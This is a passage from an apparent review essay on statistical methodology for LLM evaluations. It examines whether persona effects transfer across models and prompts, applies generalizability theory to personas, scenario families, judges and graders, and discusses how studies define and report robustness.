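| Tülu 3 | 2.1 | −1.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.3* | −3.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 1.1 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 | 0.9 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| OLMo-2 | 0.0 | −3.0 | −0.1 |

The evidence is strongest for OLMo-3, whose improvement stayed significant, at 2.0 to 3.6 points, when the researchers used a chat format, changed the order of the options or tested 45 more questions by a writer who had not seen the results. Qwen2.5's improvement was no longer significant in any of these checks.

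Even a 3.1-point improvement is modest, lowering OLMo-3's typical prediction error by about 4%, from 1.05 to 1.01 log odds. If the chance of answering A starts at 50%, a shift of 1.05 log odds would raise it to 74%, and a shift of 1.01 would raise it to 73%. Separate gains therefore describe a real regularity, but most of the error remains.

Reusing another pair's pattern with one amplitude scored below shared scaling in 40 of the 42 possible transfers among the seven pairs, 29 of them significantly, and was never significantly better. Flexible reuse was never significantly worse or better, with a median improvement of 0.03 points. In OLMo-3, refitting significantly beat all six borrowed patterns under both kinds of reuse. Failed transfers into Llama 3.1 and OLMo-2 are less informative because refitting barely helped there either and there was little pattern to predict.

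A weakly related pattern does harm because reuse imposes it at full strength. Let σ_t be the spread of the target's gains around their average, σ_s the spread of the source's gains after matching the averages, and ρ the correlation between the two sets of deviations. If all Base effects are equal, the average squared errors are roughly

shared scaling: σ_t²

reuse: σ_t² + σ_s² − 2ρσ_tσ_s.

When the two spreads are equal, reuse helps only if the correlation ρ is above 0.5. The median ρ across the transfers was 0.24, so losses are expected. Flexible reuse can shrink the borrowed differences, but it keeps at most ρ² of the improvement from refitting, or about 6% when ρ is 0.24. For OLMo-3 this would be 0.2 points, the same as the observed average. The match is partly luck, because 0.24 is a median over all the transfers.

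Noise in the estimated source gains explains little of the gap between refitting and reuse. When the researchers added a realistic amount of such noise to a target's own gains, predictions worsened by at most 17% of that gap. The borrowed patterns contain some information about individual attributes. They predicted better than the average of randomly shuffled versions in 34 of the 42 transfers, although only seven of these advantages were significant.

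A pattern found in one model may not transfer to another trained from the same checkpoint. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 share a Base checkpoint, but neither pair's gains significantly improved predictions for the other. How a model is trained may matter more. OLMo-3 first learned from example answers and then from comparisons between better and worse answers. The two stages changed persona effects by similar amounts. But compared with predicting no change, applying a single multiplier left 97% of the error in the first stage and only 27% in the second. Rescaling an old measurement may therefore work after one model update and fail after another.

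### Reworded prompts and new examples

For six of the seven pairs, Zhou and colleagues kept the model the same and changed the prompt. They fitted source gains on two prompt templates, then tested them on a template with different wording or different examples. The new wording presents the persona as the "profile of the respondent" and has the model give that respondent's selection. The table compares, in points, reuse with one amplitude and refitting with shared scaling.

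| Pair | New wording: reuse | New wording: refitting | New examples: reuse | New examples: refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −2.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| OLMo-3 | −1.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | −1.4 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Tülu 3 | −1.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

After rewording, refitting significantly beat reusing the old pattern in all six pairs, and shared scaling had better estimates than reuse in five. When only the examples changed, reuse beat shared scaling in all six pairs, significantly so in four if the source gains are treated as exact. In a separate test that added a country to the prompt, covering 16 attributes and five countries, reuse beat shared scaling in all five models and captured most of the improvement from refitting, such as 2.6 of 2.7 points in OLMo-3.

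Evaluators often have only the finished model and no Base checkpoint, but they can still use the effects measured under the old wording to predict those under the new wording. In five of six finished models, the unadjusted old effects predicted the new ones with a Q² of 0.69 to 0.81. In Qwen3, Q² was only 0.28, but scaling the old effects by a single multiplier raised it to 0.81, so the new wording had mainly changed the size of the effects. In OLMo-3, a multiplier made no difference, while refitting raised Q² from 0.70 to 0.75. Refitting gave better predictions than reusing the old effects unchanged in all six models. I think this means an old measurement is a reasonable first guess after rewording, but a poor basis for claims about which attributes matter most.

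Refitting the 171 gains to new measurements beats reusing the old ones only when there are enough questions. With 8 questions per attribute, refitting did worse than reuse in all 12 combinations of model pair and new template, because gains fitted to so little data are mostly noise. Refitting usually overtook reuse at 16 to 32 questions. A more cautious method also refits the gains but pulls them towards the old pattern unless the new data contradict it. On the median, this method beat reuse at every sample size tested, but pulling the gains towards a single common value worked about as well. The benefit therefore seems to come from limiting the noise, and the old pattern did not detectably help. At 64 questions per attribute, the new measurements require about 36,700 prompts for each model pair.

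### Patterns that look alike because of a common mean

A researcher who only compared the old and new gains would have expected reuse to work. For the template that changed both the wording and the examples, the correlations between source and target gains were .97 to .99. These are *uncentred* correlations, which multiply the two lists of gains item by item, add up the products and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

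r = Σ g_s g_t / √(Σ g_s² × Σ g_t²).

Psychologists use the same measure to compare factors, the underlying dimensions that a statistical analysis derives from test results. By convention, they treat two factors as virtually identical if the measure is .95 or more. However, it measures gains from zero. If all the gains are near 2, the products are all near 4, and the correlation is high regardless of how the attributes differ from each other.

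In the invented example, Σ g_s g_t is 16.0 and both sums of squares are 16.36, so r is .98. Subtracting the average gain of 2 leaves +0.3, +0.3, −0.3 and −0.3 for the source and +0.3, −0.3, +0.3 and −0.3 for the target. The products of these pairs add up to zero, so the *centred* correlation is 0, and the .98 arises only because both sets of gains average 2.

The same happens in the real data. Each pair has two correlations in the table, one for each source template. The last column compares reuse with shared scaling, in points.

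| Pair | Uncentred | Centred | Reuse minus shared scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | .977, .981 | .151, .378 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | .987, .989 | .198, .269 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | .975, .977 | .345, .553 | −2.0 |
| OLMo-3 | .975, .972 | .458, .458 | −1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | .985, .987 | .406, .606 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 | .991, .989 | .502, .629 | 0.5 |

The uncentred correlations barely distinguish the pairs. The centred ones range from .15 to .63, and reuse helps only in Qwen3, the one pair in which both are above .5. This fits the rough threshold derived above, but six pairs are too few to confirm it, and Zhou and colleagues warn against using these correlations as a cutoff for reuse. No cutoff is needed if the predictions are tested on new questions.

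Correlations between persona cues have a related problem: large differences between questions hide small gaps between groups, as the audits of user descriptions showed. Simulations of individual people have the same problem. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), GPT-4.1 received detailed personas of real survey participants. Its average answers to 133 items correlated at .774 with the human averages, but once each item's human average was subtracted, its answers hardly followed the differences between people. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a study of couples, removes the average profile before comparing partners, since two people can look similar just because both are typical.

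Persona effects can also seem more reproducible than they are when all personas shift scores in the same direction. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models high or low levels of five personality traits by changing the activity of selected neurons. They call the effects reproducible, largely because the direction of the effects agreed across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But all ten personas raised average accuracy on an instruction-following test and lowered it on a reasoning test. High and low openness are very unlikely to both help for reasons specific to openness. The models may instead agree because interfering with these neurons has similar side effects in all four.

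Chen and colleagues also subtract accuracy under the low version of a trait from accuracy under the high version, which gives better evidence because it removes this common shift. The difference had the same sign as the overall average in 90.5% of combinations of model and test for openness and extraversion, and in 57.1% for neuroticism. An effect that keeps its sign can still vary greatly in size, so these figures do not measure how well one model's results would predict another's.

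### Small models, forced choices and short descriptions

Zhou and colleagues tested models far smaller than today's leading ones, and persona effects may change with size. Chen and colleagues found that effects on reasoning and mathematics tests shrank sharply in a model with 14 billion parameters, though effects on instruction-following did not. The seven pairs also answered the same questions, and some pairs are closely related, so the 42 transfers amount to far fewer than 42 independent replications.

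The method covers only effects that a multiplier can describe. If a persona has no effect in the Base model, the method predicts no effect after training, whatever the multiplier, even if training has created one. Another way of representing the effects might transfer better.

The effects are also differences in the probability of answering A or B, so a pattern that predicts new forced-choice answers well may still not predict a model's free answers or actions. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave models personas meant to make them more agreeable or self-controlled. The personas clearly changed how the models described themselves, but mostly had no detectable effect on behavioural tasks. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that assigned personas made self-descriptions more consistent without linking them more closely to behaviour.

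Most of the prompts describe a person in one short sentence, whereas simulations often use a full profile. When Zhou and colleagues put a trait into a long synthetic profile, its effect in the Base models shrank to 2–10% of its size in isolation. In Qwen2.5, the remaining effect was smaller than the rounding error of the usual low-precision arithmetic, so they reran that model at higher precision. Refitting then improved predictions for inserted traits by 12.7 points, but such figures are relative to very small effects. Across the six pairs, typical error fell by at most about 0.1 log-odds.

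Predicting a model's answers is also easier than predicting people's. The researchers selected 141 differences between groups in US surveys, such as between married and unmarried respondents, and checked whether models got the direction right. The trained models were right for 57% to 70% of the differences, compared with 50% for guessing. When the human respondents were split in half, the direction in one half matched the direction in the other 95% of the time.

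## How many personas and scenarios a general claim needs

Evaluators need answers from a new setting to test a persona effect there, but they can use a single grid of results to estimate how much their finding would change with other personas and scenario families. Suppose they compare models A and B with four personas in three families, and A's failure rate is 5 points lower on average. The limited number of runs makes even a claim about these 12 combinations uncertain. To claim that A does better with similar users and tasks, they must also account for how the result might have differed with other personas and families.

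### Fixed and random factors

Given the same data, statisticians treat a factor such as persona as *fixed* if the claim covers only the personas tested, and as *random* if the claim extends to a larger population that those personas represent.

Clark (1973), in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*, criticised psychologists for drawing conclusions about language in general from analyses that treated the tested words as the only ones of interest. An experimenter might have 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, find that they read the nouns faster, and conclude that people read nouns faster than verbs in general. The usual analysis treated the people as a sample but not the words, so a few unusually easy nouns could produce a significant result that would disappear with other nouns, however many people took part.

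Yarkoni makes a broader version of this argument in *The generalizability crisis*. Psychologists routinely treat participants as a random factor, but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend to generalise over them. Yarkoni argues that this can greatly inflate the false positive rate and lead to sweeping claims that the statistics don't support. In a language model evaluation, repeated runs correspond to Clark's readers, while personas and scenario families correspond to the words.

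### The error variance of a grid

*Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing and set out in a book in 1972, splits the variation in scores by source and uses the result to plan better tests. For an average effect over a grid in which every persona meets every family,

error variance = σ²_P / n_P + σ²_F / n_F + σ²_R / (n_P × n_F).

Here n_P and n_F are the numbers of personas and families, and σ²_P and σ²_F are the variances of the effect between personas and between families. The remainder, σ²_R, combines the interaction between persona and family with the noise from a limited number of runs. The standard error is the square root of the total.

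Suppose the three variances are 16, 36 and 36, so that A's lead over B has a standard deviation of 4 points between personas and 6 points between families.

| Personas | Families | Persona term | Family term | Remainder term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 3 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 18 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

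The second and third designs both have 36 cells, but adding families reduces the standard error much more than adding personas does. With only three families, the standard error can't fall below 3.5 points (√12), however many personas the evaluators add. A 5-point lead is about 1.1 standard errors in the first design and about 2.5 in the last.

Adding runs to each cell reduces only the part of the remainder that comes from noise. If each cell has 200 runs per model and failure rates are near 30%, as in the earlier invented grid, noise accounts for about 21 of the remainder's variance of 36. Even unlimited runs would lower the first design's standard error only from 4.4 to 4.2 points.

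If the claim covers only the 12 cells tested, noise is the only source of error, and the standard error is √(21/12), or 1.3 points. If A and B were equally good on average over all personas and families, an evaluator who used this figure for the general claim would still find a significant difference about 55% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A claim can also treat one factor as fixed and the other as random. For example, an operator who handles only these three families but serves many kinds of user can drop the family term, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points.

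Repeated runs can give a false impression of certainty. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge that always gives the same score to the same prompt has a reliability of 1.000 under repetition, even if rewording its instructions would change the scores. Caching can also create this impression. When Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had judges score each answer three times, the service relaying the requests at first returned a stored copy of the earlier response in 99.8% of repeated cases, so the noise appeared to be zero.

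The formula also needs estimates of the variances, which are imprecise when they come from only a few personas or families. If three families give an estimated standard deviation of 6 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 3 to 38 points, even if each family's effect is known exactly and the effects are normally distributed across families. With nine families, it runs from about 4 to 11.5. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports that, in 200 simulated studies with three wordings of a judge's instructions, the estimated variance between wordings was right on average but imprecise in any one study.

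### Models and prompts that rate lessons

Three recent studies apply this kind of analysis to language models, with different factors in place of personas and families. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. They gave each model three types of prompt: a basic one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with more detail about the rating scale. The main analysis covers four aspects of teaching, including how the teacher manages behaviour and corrects students' errors.

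Hardy and Kim compared the ratings with how much each teacher's students improved over the year relative to what their earlier results predicted. They put both on a common scale, squared the difference, and split the variance of this error by source. The table shows some of the shares.

| Source of variation | Number tested | Estimated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 16 | 7% | 2–18% |
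| Prompt type | 3 | 2% | 0–58% |
| Aspect of teaching | 4 | 8% | 1–62% |
| Model × aspect × lesson | – | 19% | 5–23% |
| Model × prompt × lesson | – | 14% | 4–17% |

They conclude that choosing a different model or prompt is unlikely to fix the errors reliably, since these choices account for only 15% of the variation. Their interactions with particular lessons account for more, but using them would require knowing in advance which model or prompt suits which lesson.

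The evidence about models is much better than the evidence about prompts. The interval for prompt types runs from 0 to 58%, so prompts could be irrelevant or the largest source of error. Hardy and Kim interpret the wide interval as a sign that prompts are "brittle" and occasionally add a large error. A simpler explanation is that three prompts are too few to show how much prompts vary in general. The interval for the four aspects of teaching is similarly wide, while the one for the 16 models is much narrower.

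Hardy and Kim treat the three prompts as a sample from a wider set of common strategies, which is also doubtful. Messing, who uses the same theory, requires the wordings in such a sample to keep the task, the scoring rules and the amount of reasoning the same, because changing these could change what the prompt measures. Under that rule, a basic prompt and a step-by-step prompt are separate conditions to report, and comparing them reveals little about the effect of ordinary rewording.

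A *decision study* uses the estimated variances to predict how reliable other designs would be. Hardy and Kim asked how many models and prompts they would need to average over to measure the error that models share on a given aspect of a given lesson. Reliability here is the proportion of variance in the averages that reflects this shared error, so 1 is perfect. With 16 models and three prompts, it was 0.66. Putting their median variance shares into the same reliability formula gives about 0.08 for one model with one prompt.

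### Essay graders and essay tasks

The choice between fixed and random has a large effect in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025). Thirty American college students learning Chinese each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained human raters and seven language models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6.

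The researchers wanted to know how reliably the scores rank the students. For one rater and one task, the reliability is

σ²_S / (σ²_S + σ²_ST + σ²_SR + σ²_rest),

where σ²_S is the variance between students, σ²_ST shows how much their order changes from task to task, and σ²_SR how much it changes from rater to rater. The last term is what remains. A hard task or a strict rater that lowers every student's score equally doesn't affect the order, so the formula leaves out such differences.

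For email replies scored by language models, the four variances are 0.345, 0.433, 0.021 and 0.396, which gives a reliability of 0.345/1.195, or 0.289, for a claim about email tasks in general. If the claim covers only the task tested, differences in how well students handle that task are part of what the test should measure. Adding the variance from those differences, 0.433, to the numerator raises the reliability to 0.651.

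| Claim | People: stories | People: emails | Models: stories | Models: emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This task only (tasks fixed) | .750 | .850 | .540 | .651 |
| Tasks like this one (tasks random) | .566 | .535 | .392 | .289 |

Emails look like the more reliable test in the first row, which corresponds to the usual measure of agreement between raters, but stories look more reliable in the second. Raters agree well about who wrote the better reply to a particular email, but they would rank the students differently on a different email. With a single email task, even an unlimited number of language-model raters would reach a reliability of only 0.345/(0.345 + 0.433), or 0.44. Two email tasks with two of these raters would reach 0.51.

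Adding raters can even make scores less reliable. For emails, the average score from one person and two language models was less reliable than the average from one person and one model, because the two models were less reliable than the person and made up two thirds of the average.

Song and colleagues treat both tasks and raters as random, but they used only two tasks of each type and two human raters. They chose the seven language models for variety rather than at random, though four are versions of ChatGPT.

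### Variation within and between personas

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) measured variation between repeated runs separately from variation between personas. They had 15 models each play 100 personas from PersonaHub and answer the 30 questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard psychological test, on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times per persona, giving 30,000 answers per model.

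The variation within a persona is the standard deviation of those ten answers, averaged over all personas and questions. Costa and colleagues call its inverse "moral robustness". To measure the variation across personas, they average each persona's ten answers to a question, take the standard deviation of the 100 averages, and then average over the questions. They call the result "moral susceptibility". The table gives both variations as standard deviations in points on the answer scale.

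| Model | Within a persona | Across personas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

The models differ by a factor of 33 in how consistently they repeat an answer, but only by a factor of 1.6 in how much the persona changes it. In all 15 models, the persona affects the answer more than chance variation between runs does.

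These figures show that repeated runs add little precision to an estimate of a model's average answer over many personas. If DeepSeek V3, one of the noisiest models, were equally noisy for every persona and question, its average answer to a question would have a standard error of about 0.076 points with 100 personas and one run each. Ten runs each would lower this only to 0.070. Collecting the same 1,000 answers from 1,000 personas, with one run each, would lower it to about 0.024.

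In this study, "robustness" measures only how consistently a model answers when the same prompt is repeated at a temperature of 0.1. There is little randomness at that temperature, and at zero the measure would become infinite. A model could score very well and still change its answer when someone rewords the question.

Costa and colleagues calculate the uncertainty of susceptibility by resampling the personas, which treats personas as random and the 30 questions as fixed. Fixing the questions suits a standard questionnaire but doesn't support claims about other moral questions. They also dropped a persona from a model's results if at least one question never received a valid rating. The remaining personas therefore differ somewhat between models, and the dropped ones are probably among the more provocative.

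### Whether there is a population to sample

The formula for general claims assumes that the personas and families are random draws from definable populations. Few of the evaluations described so far meet this condition, because researchers or language models wrote most of the personas and scenarios. *Who's Asking?* drew personas at random, but from PersonaHub, so its results support a claim about PersonaHub's synthetic descriptions and not about the people who use chatbots.

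The share of variance that personas explain depends on how much the personas researchers choose differ from each other. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variance in the models' self-reports, and the wording of the prompt explained less than 1%. But the study included low-intensity personas, which averaged about 1 point on the self-report scale, and high-intensity personas, which averaged about 29, so a large persona share was almost guaranteed. Among the high-intensity personas alone, the average ranged from 28.2 to 30.1 across prompt formats. In a study limited to those personas, wording would probably have explained a larger share of the variance.

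The same problem arises with judges. Anand had nine judges score 42 systems, each a combination of a model and a prompt, on questions from several benchmarks, and estimated how reliably a single judge could tell the systems apart. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, a single judge's reliability could not exceed 0.600 even with unlimited questions. Three of the nine judges, including a deliberately weak one, were there only to test how the choice of judges affects the result. With only the six current models as judges, the limit rose to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 25 to five. Each result describes a different population of judges, so neither is simply the correct one.

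Differences among synthetic personas also resemble differences among real people less than the personas' descriptions suggest. *Item-Mean Surrogates* used generalizability theory to estimate how much of the difference in people's answers to particular questions is stable over time. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of this stable part, while a language model given a detailed persona of each person recovered about 10%. Persona variance estimated from such simulations is therefore a poor guide to how much a result would vary among real users.

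Personas written by one language model may resemble each other more than independently chosen ones would. Anand found something similar among open-weight judges, which disagreed 2.17 times as much across model families as within them. If one model writes 50 personas that are mostly variations on the same few characters, dividing the persona variance by 50 underestimates the error.

### Which source matters most

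Defenders of the method can reply that evaluators can improve a test without an exact standard error, because rough variances may be enough to decide whether to spend the budget on more personas, families, judges or runs. Messing takes this view, calling the method "a diagnostic tool rather than a mechanical rule" and recommending a small pilot study that includes the factors likely to vary in real use.

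In Messing's analysis of 141 answers from a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the error variance, and the judges' disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight runs of each combination would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the judge, differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance, so adding questions was the best use of the budget.

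These priorities were fairly stable. Judge-related terms made up 73% of the variance in the safety example, and between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. The main advice in Anand's study doesn't depend on the panel either. MT-Bench had the lowest limit of the four question sets with both groups of judges, and adding questions could not raise it for either group. More than one judge is needed whatever the population, though the exact number varies.

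The reply is weaker when several sources of variance are of similar size or the pilot is very small. In the invented grid with four personas and three families, families contribute 12 to the error variance and personas 4, so adding families looks like the better choice. But if the family variance of 36 was estimated from only three families, its 95% interval extends down to about 10, and families could contribute as little as 3.3, less than the personas. With nine families in the pilot, the interval would extend down only to about 16. The grid's three families would then contribute at least 5.5, and adding families would remain the better choice, provided the persona variance is 16.

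## How the studies define robustness and report its limits

Evaluators who know which source of variation matters most must still decide how much variation they can accept. Researchers set different limits, so "robust" can mean different things in different studies. The table compares seven studies. Where the authors don't state a standard, it gives the one their analysis implies.

| Study | Varied | Held fixed | Kind of finding | Standard of robustness | Form of report |
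|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohtadi and colleagues | Judge's role, judge model | Document summaries, grading prompt, search systems | Ranking of search systems | High agreement with the human ranking | Full grid of τ and RBO, mean rank shifts |
| Weeber and colleagues | Cue that conveys the user's persona | Questions, personas, tested models | Contrasts between groups | Same differences under every cue | Correlations, counts of significant differences |
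| ECom-Bench | Customer's mood, patience and clarity | Agent, tasks, simulator model | Level (one agent's success rate) | Similar success with every customer | Full grid of eight customers |
| Aquilina and colleagues | Delusion, theme, pace of distress, tested model | Each persona's background | Contrast (effect of a delusion) | Same direction with a second judge | Averages by model, interaction estimates |
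| *ContextAdapt* | Profession, template, stakes, judge | Rule that decides the right answer | Levels, contrasts and rankings | Little change when one part is left out | Averages with leave-one-out ranges |
| Zhou and colleagues (persona effects) | Training stage, model pair, prompt wording | Attributes, answer format | Contrast (effect of an attribute) | Better predictions than a single multiplier | Prediction scores on new questions |
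| *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* | Persona or none, tested model, judge | Tasks, constraints, checklists | Contrast (effect of a persona) | Same sign with every judge | Effects by model and by judge |

### Which standard suits which decision

Some decisions depend only on the direction of an effect. A developer choosing between two prompts that cost the same can pick the better one without knowing how much better it is. But judges can agree on a direction by chance. If a change had no effect on any of five measures and four judges made independent errors, all four would agree on the direction for at least one measure about half the time. Judges who read the same responses also share some of their error, which makes chance agreement even more common.

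An operator who weighs a benefit against a cost needs the effect to be similar in size across users and scenarios. The evaluators should say how large a difference they would tolerate, and claim similarity only if the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. In the invented grid, A's lead in medical scenarios is 12 points with novices and 10 with experts. The 95% interval for this 2-point difference runs from −11 to +15, so the data don't show that the two leads are similar. Weeber and colleagues use a much stricter standard, testing whether the correlation between two cues is less than exactly 1. With enough data, even a trivial difference would fail that test.

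Buyers who choose among several models care most about the ranking. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) set its standard before collecting the data. Five LLM judges compared nine systems, and the median τ with the ranking from human votes had to reach 0.8. It reached 0.667, so the study reported that its hypothesis had failed. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so the threshold allowed at most three reversed pairs, and the median judge had six. The judges varied widely, as two reversed only two pairs each and another reversed 15. A majority vote of all five reversed four pairs, one more than the threshold allowed. Random mistakes at each judge's usual error rate could explain that judge's result, so the study doesn't show that any judge systematically favoured particular systems.

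Safety approval calls for a limit on the failure rate for the worst-affected kind of user, because good results with most users don't protect the rest. Suppose a model has no failures in 200 independent runs with one kind of user. At 95% confidence, its true failure rate with that kind is below 1.5%. If the evaluators test 100 kinds of user this way and want 95% confidence in all the limits together, each limit rises to 3.7%, even if the model never fails a test. Testing more kinds of user therefore takes more runs with each kind to support the same limit, and the limits still cover only the kinds tested.

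Defining robustness as successful prediction is useful for anyone who wants to reuse an old measurement, such as a researcher who has switched to a newer model. Testing it requires fresh answers from the new setting and a simple baseline that the prediction must beat, like the single multiplier in Zhou and colleagues' study.

### What each form of report hides

A full grid lets readers recombine the results for their own users, but it doesn't show which differences are noise. Mohtadi and colleagues print 96 win rates, each the share of queries on which a role agreed better with the human labels than the default judge did. For each judge, they bold the best of the eight roles. GPT-4o-mini's best role on DL20 won on 61.1% of the 54 queries. If every role were as likely to win as to lose, and the roles varied independently, the best of eight would still win on about 60% of queries by chance.

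An average with a range is easier to read, but the range depends on the number of cells. Even without real differences, the highest and lowest of 10 cells lie about 3 standard errors apart on average, and the highest and lowest of 100 cells about 5. A study that tests more personas can therefore look less robust. Leave-one-out ranges have the opposite problem. With n equally weighted families, removing one changes the average by

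(average − that family's result) / (n − 1).

In a study with 12 families, a family that lies 22 points below the average moves it by only 2 points.

Counts of cells don't show the size of each effect, and often don't show its uncertainty. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, by Ji, Lee and colleagues, counts gains in expert depth for seven of the eight models it tested. Among those seven, Qwen3.5-4B gained 0.99 on a scale from 1 to 5, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 0.05, which could be chance (p = 0.11).

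Rank agreement does not reveal a shift that affects all models similarly. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, the rankings from two judges had a Spearman's correlation of .96, the value that swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of seven would give. But of the same 9,874 checklist items, one judge marked 1,764 as failed and the other marked 1,183. If a developer had set a limit on failed items, a model could meet it with one judge and exceed it with the other.

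An interaction estimate with an interval addresses the question most directly, but it depends on the scale. Suppose a change in the prompt raises failures from 10% to 20% with novices and from 40% to 50% with experts. Both rates rise by 10 percentage points, so there is no interaction on that scale. But the odds of failure rise by a factor of 2.25 with novices and 1.5 with experts, which is an interaction on the odds scale. Reports should therefore state the scale and give the underlying rates.

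Interactions are also hard to measure precisely. If half the runs use novices and half use experts, the difference between the novice gap and the expert gap has twice the standard error of the average gap. Measuring that difference as precisely as the average gap would take four times as many runs. If the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, it may therefore mean only that the test had too few runs.

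### Choosing cells after seeing the results

A breakdown can mislead even if every number in it is correct, because authors choose which cells to discuss. They also need to allow for chance findings among many comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25% for 20. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those that authors declare significant. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

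p(k) ≤ (k / m) × 5%,

and accepts the first k. If the three smallest of 20 p-values are 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.2% and the rest exceed 5%, it accepts two of them. Bonferroni accepts one.

*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 studies in which simulated users tried out products and services for industry partners. The studies differed in whether they corrected for multiple comparisons. In the study of a contract letter, the researchers named one main comparison in advance and corrected 19 others. In a survey of scientists' research priorities, they corrected none of the 12 comparisons, although the six clear differences had p-values below 0.001 and would have survived a Bonferroni correction. Their software applies no correction by default, and they treat its significance labels for subgroups as exploratory.

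Statistical corrections don't help with comparisons that readers never see. In one of these studies, simulated drivers either volunteered their travel preferences to a car assistant or waited for it to ask. When the task was to cancel a stop, the assistant respected the preferences 18 to 44 points more often if drivers volunteered them, across the three models used to play the driver. When the task was to add a breakfast stop for drivers who wanted to avoid tolls, the differences for the three models were +4, −36 and +14 points. The text says that the breakfast results depended on the model, but the main figure shows only the cancellation task, so someone who looked only at the figure would think the effect was more general than it is.

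Evaluators can remove much of this freedom by declaring the variations beforehand. *Validity*, the guide to the LLMRagent software package for experiments with language models, recommends generating a fixed set of paraphrases before the experiment so that nobody can search for a favourable wording. The software then reports how much the results change along each axis, such as temperature or wording, and flags fragile ones. According to the guide, a flag is a reason to look closer, not a conclusion.

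### A claim limited by its judges

Ji and colleagues took tasks from real chat logs in which users had given the model a role, such as cardiologist, and ran eight models on each task with and without the role. Both versions had the same constraints and checklist. Qwen3.5-397B simulated the user and was the main judge, but it was also one of the eight models tested, so its judgements might have been biased towards its own style of answer.

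To check this, the researchers took 200 pairs of its responses and had judges from three other families score them against the same checklists. The table shows the persona's effect on each measure, in points on a 1-to-5 scale. The paper gives no standard errors for the 200 pairs, so the last column gives estimates based on the spread in the full data, assuming the other judges' scores vary about as much.

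| Measure | All pairs, Qwen judge | 200 pairs: Qwen | Gemini | GPT | Claude | Rough standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fidelity (complete, usable output) | +0.80 | +0.49 | +0.63 | +0.60 | +0.52 | 0.10 |
| Expert depth | +0.96 | +0.35 | +0.37 | +0.28 | +0.05 | 0.08 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Domain correctness | +0.45 | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.15 | 0.08 |
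| Consistency across turns | +0.38 | +0.11 | +0.12 | −0.45 | −0.40 | 0.06 |

The sign is the same across all four judges for procedural fidelity, expert depth and unsupported specifics (such as invented statistics or citations). Ji and colleagues restrict their general claims to these measures because the sign varies between judges for domain correctness and consistency.

This rule is sensible, but the sign of an effect is a crude guide on its own. Only procedural fidelity clearly improves with every judge. Claude's +0.05 for expert depth is less than one standard error from zero, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the gain the other judges found. The judges seem to disagree about consistency, where the GPT and Claude effects are about seven standard errors below zero. For domain correctness, all four effects are within two standard errors of zero, so the split in sign may be chance.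 Because the judges scored the same responses, comparing their scores directly for each pair could show more precisely whether they disagree.

The 200 pairs also appear unusual. With the same judge and the same tested model, the effect on expert depth was 0.96 in the full data but only 0.35 in these pairs. The difference is more than seven standard errors, far too large to be explained by random sampling. Ji and colleagues use the subset only to check the direction of effects, and the table shows why they couldn't use it to check their size.

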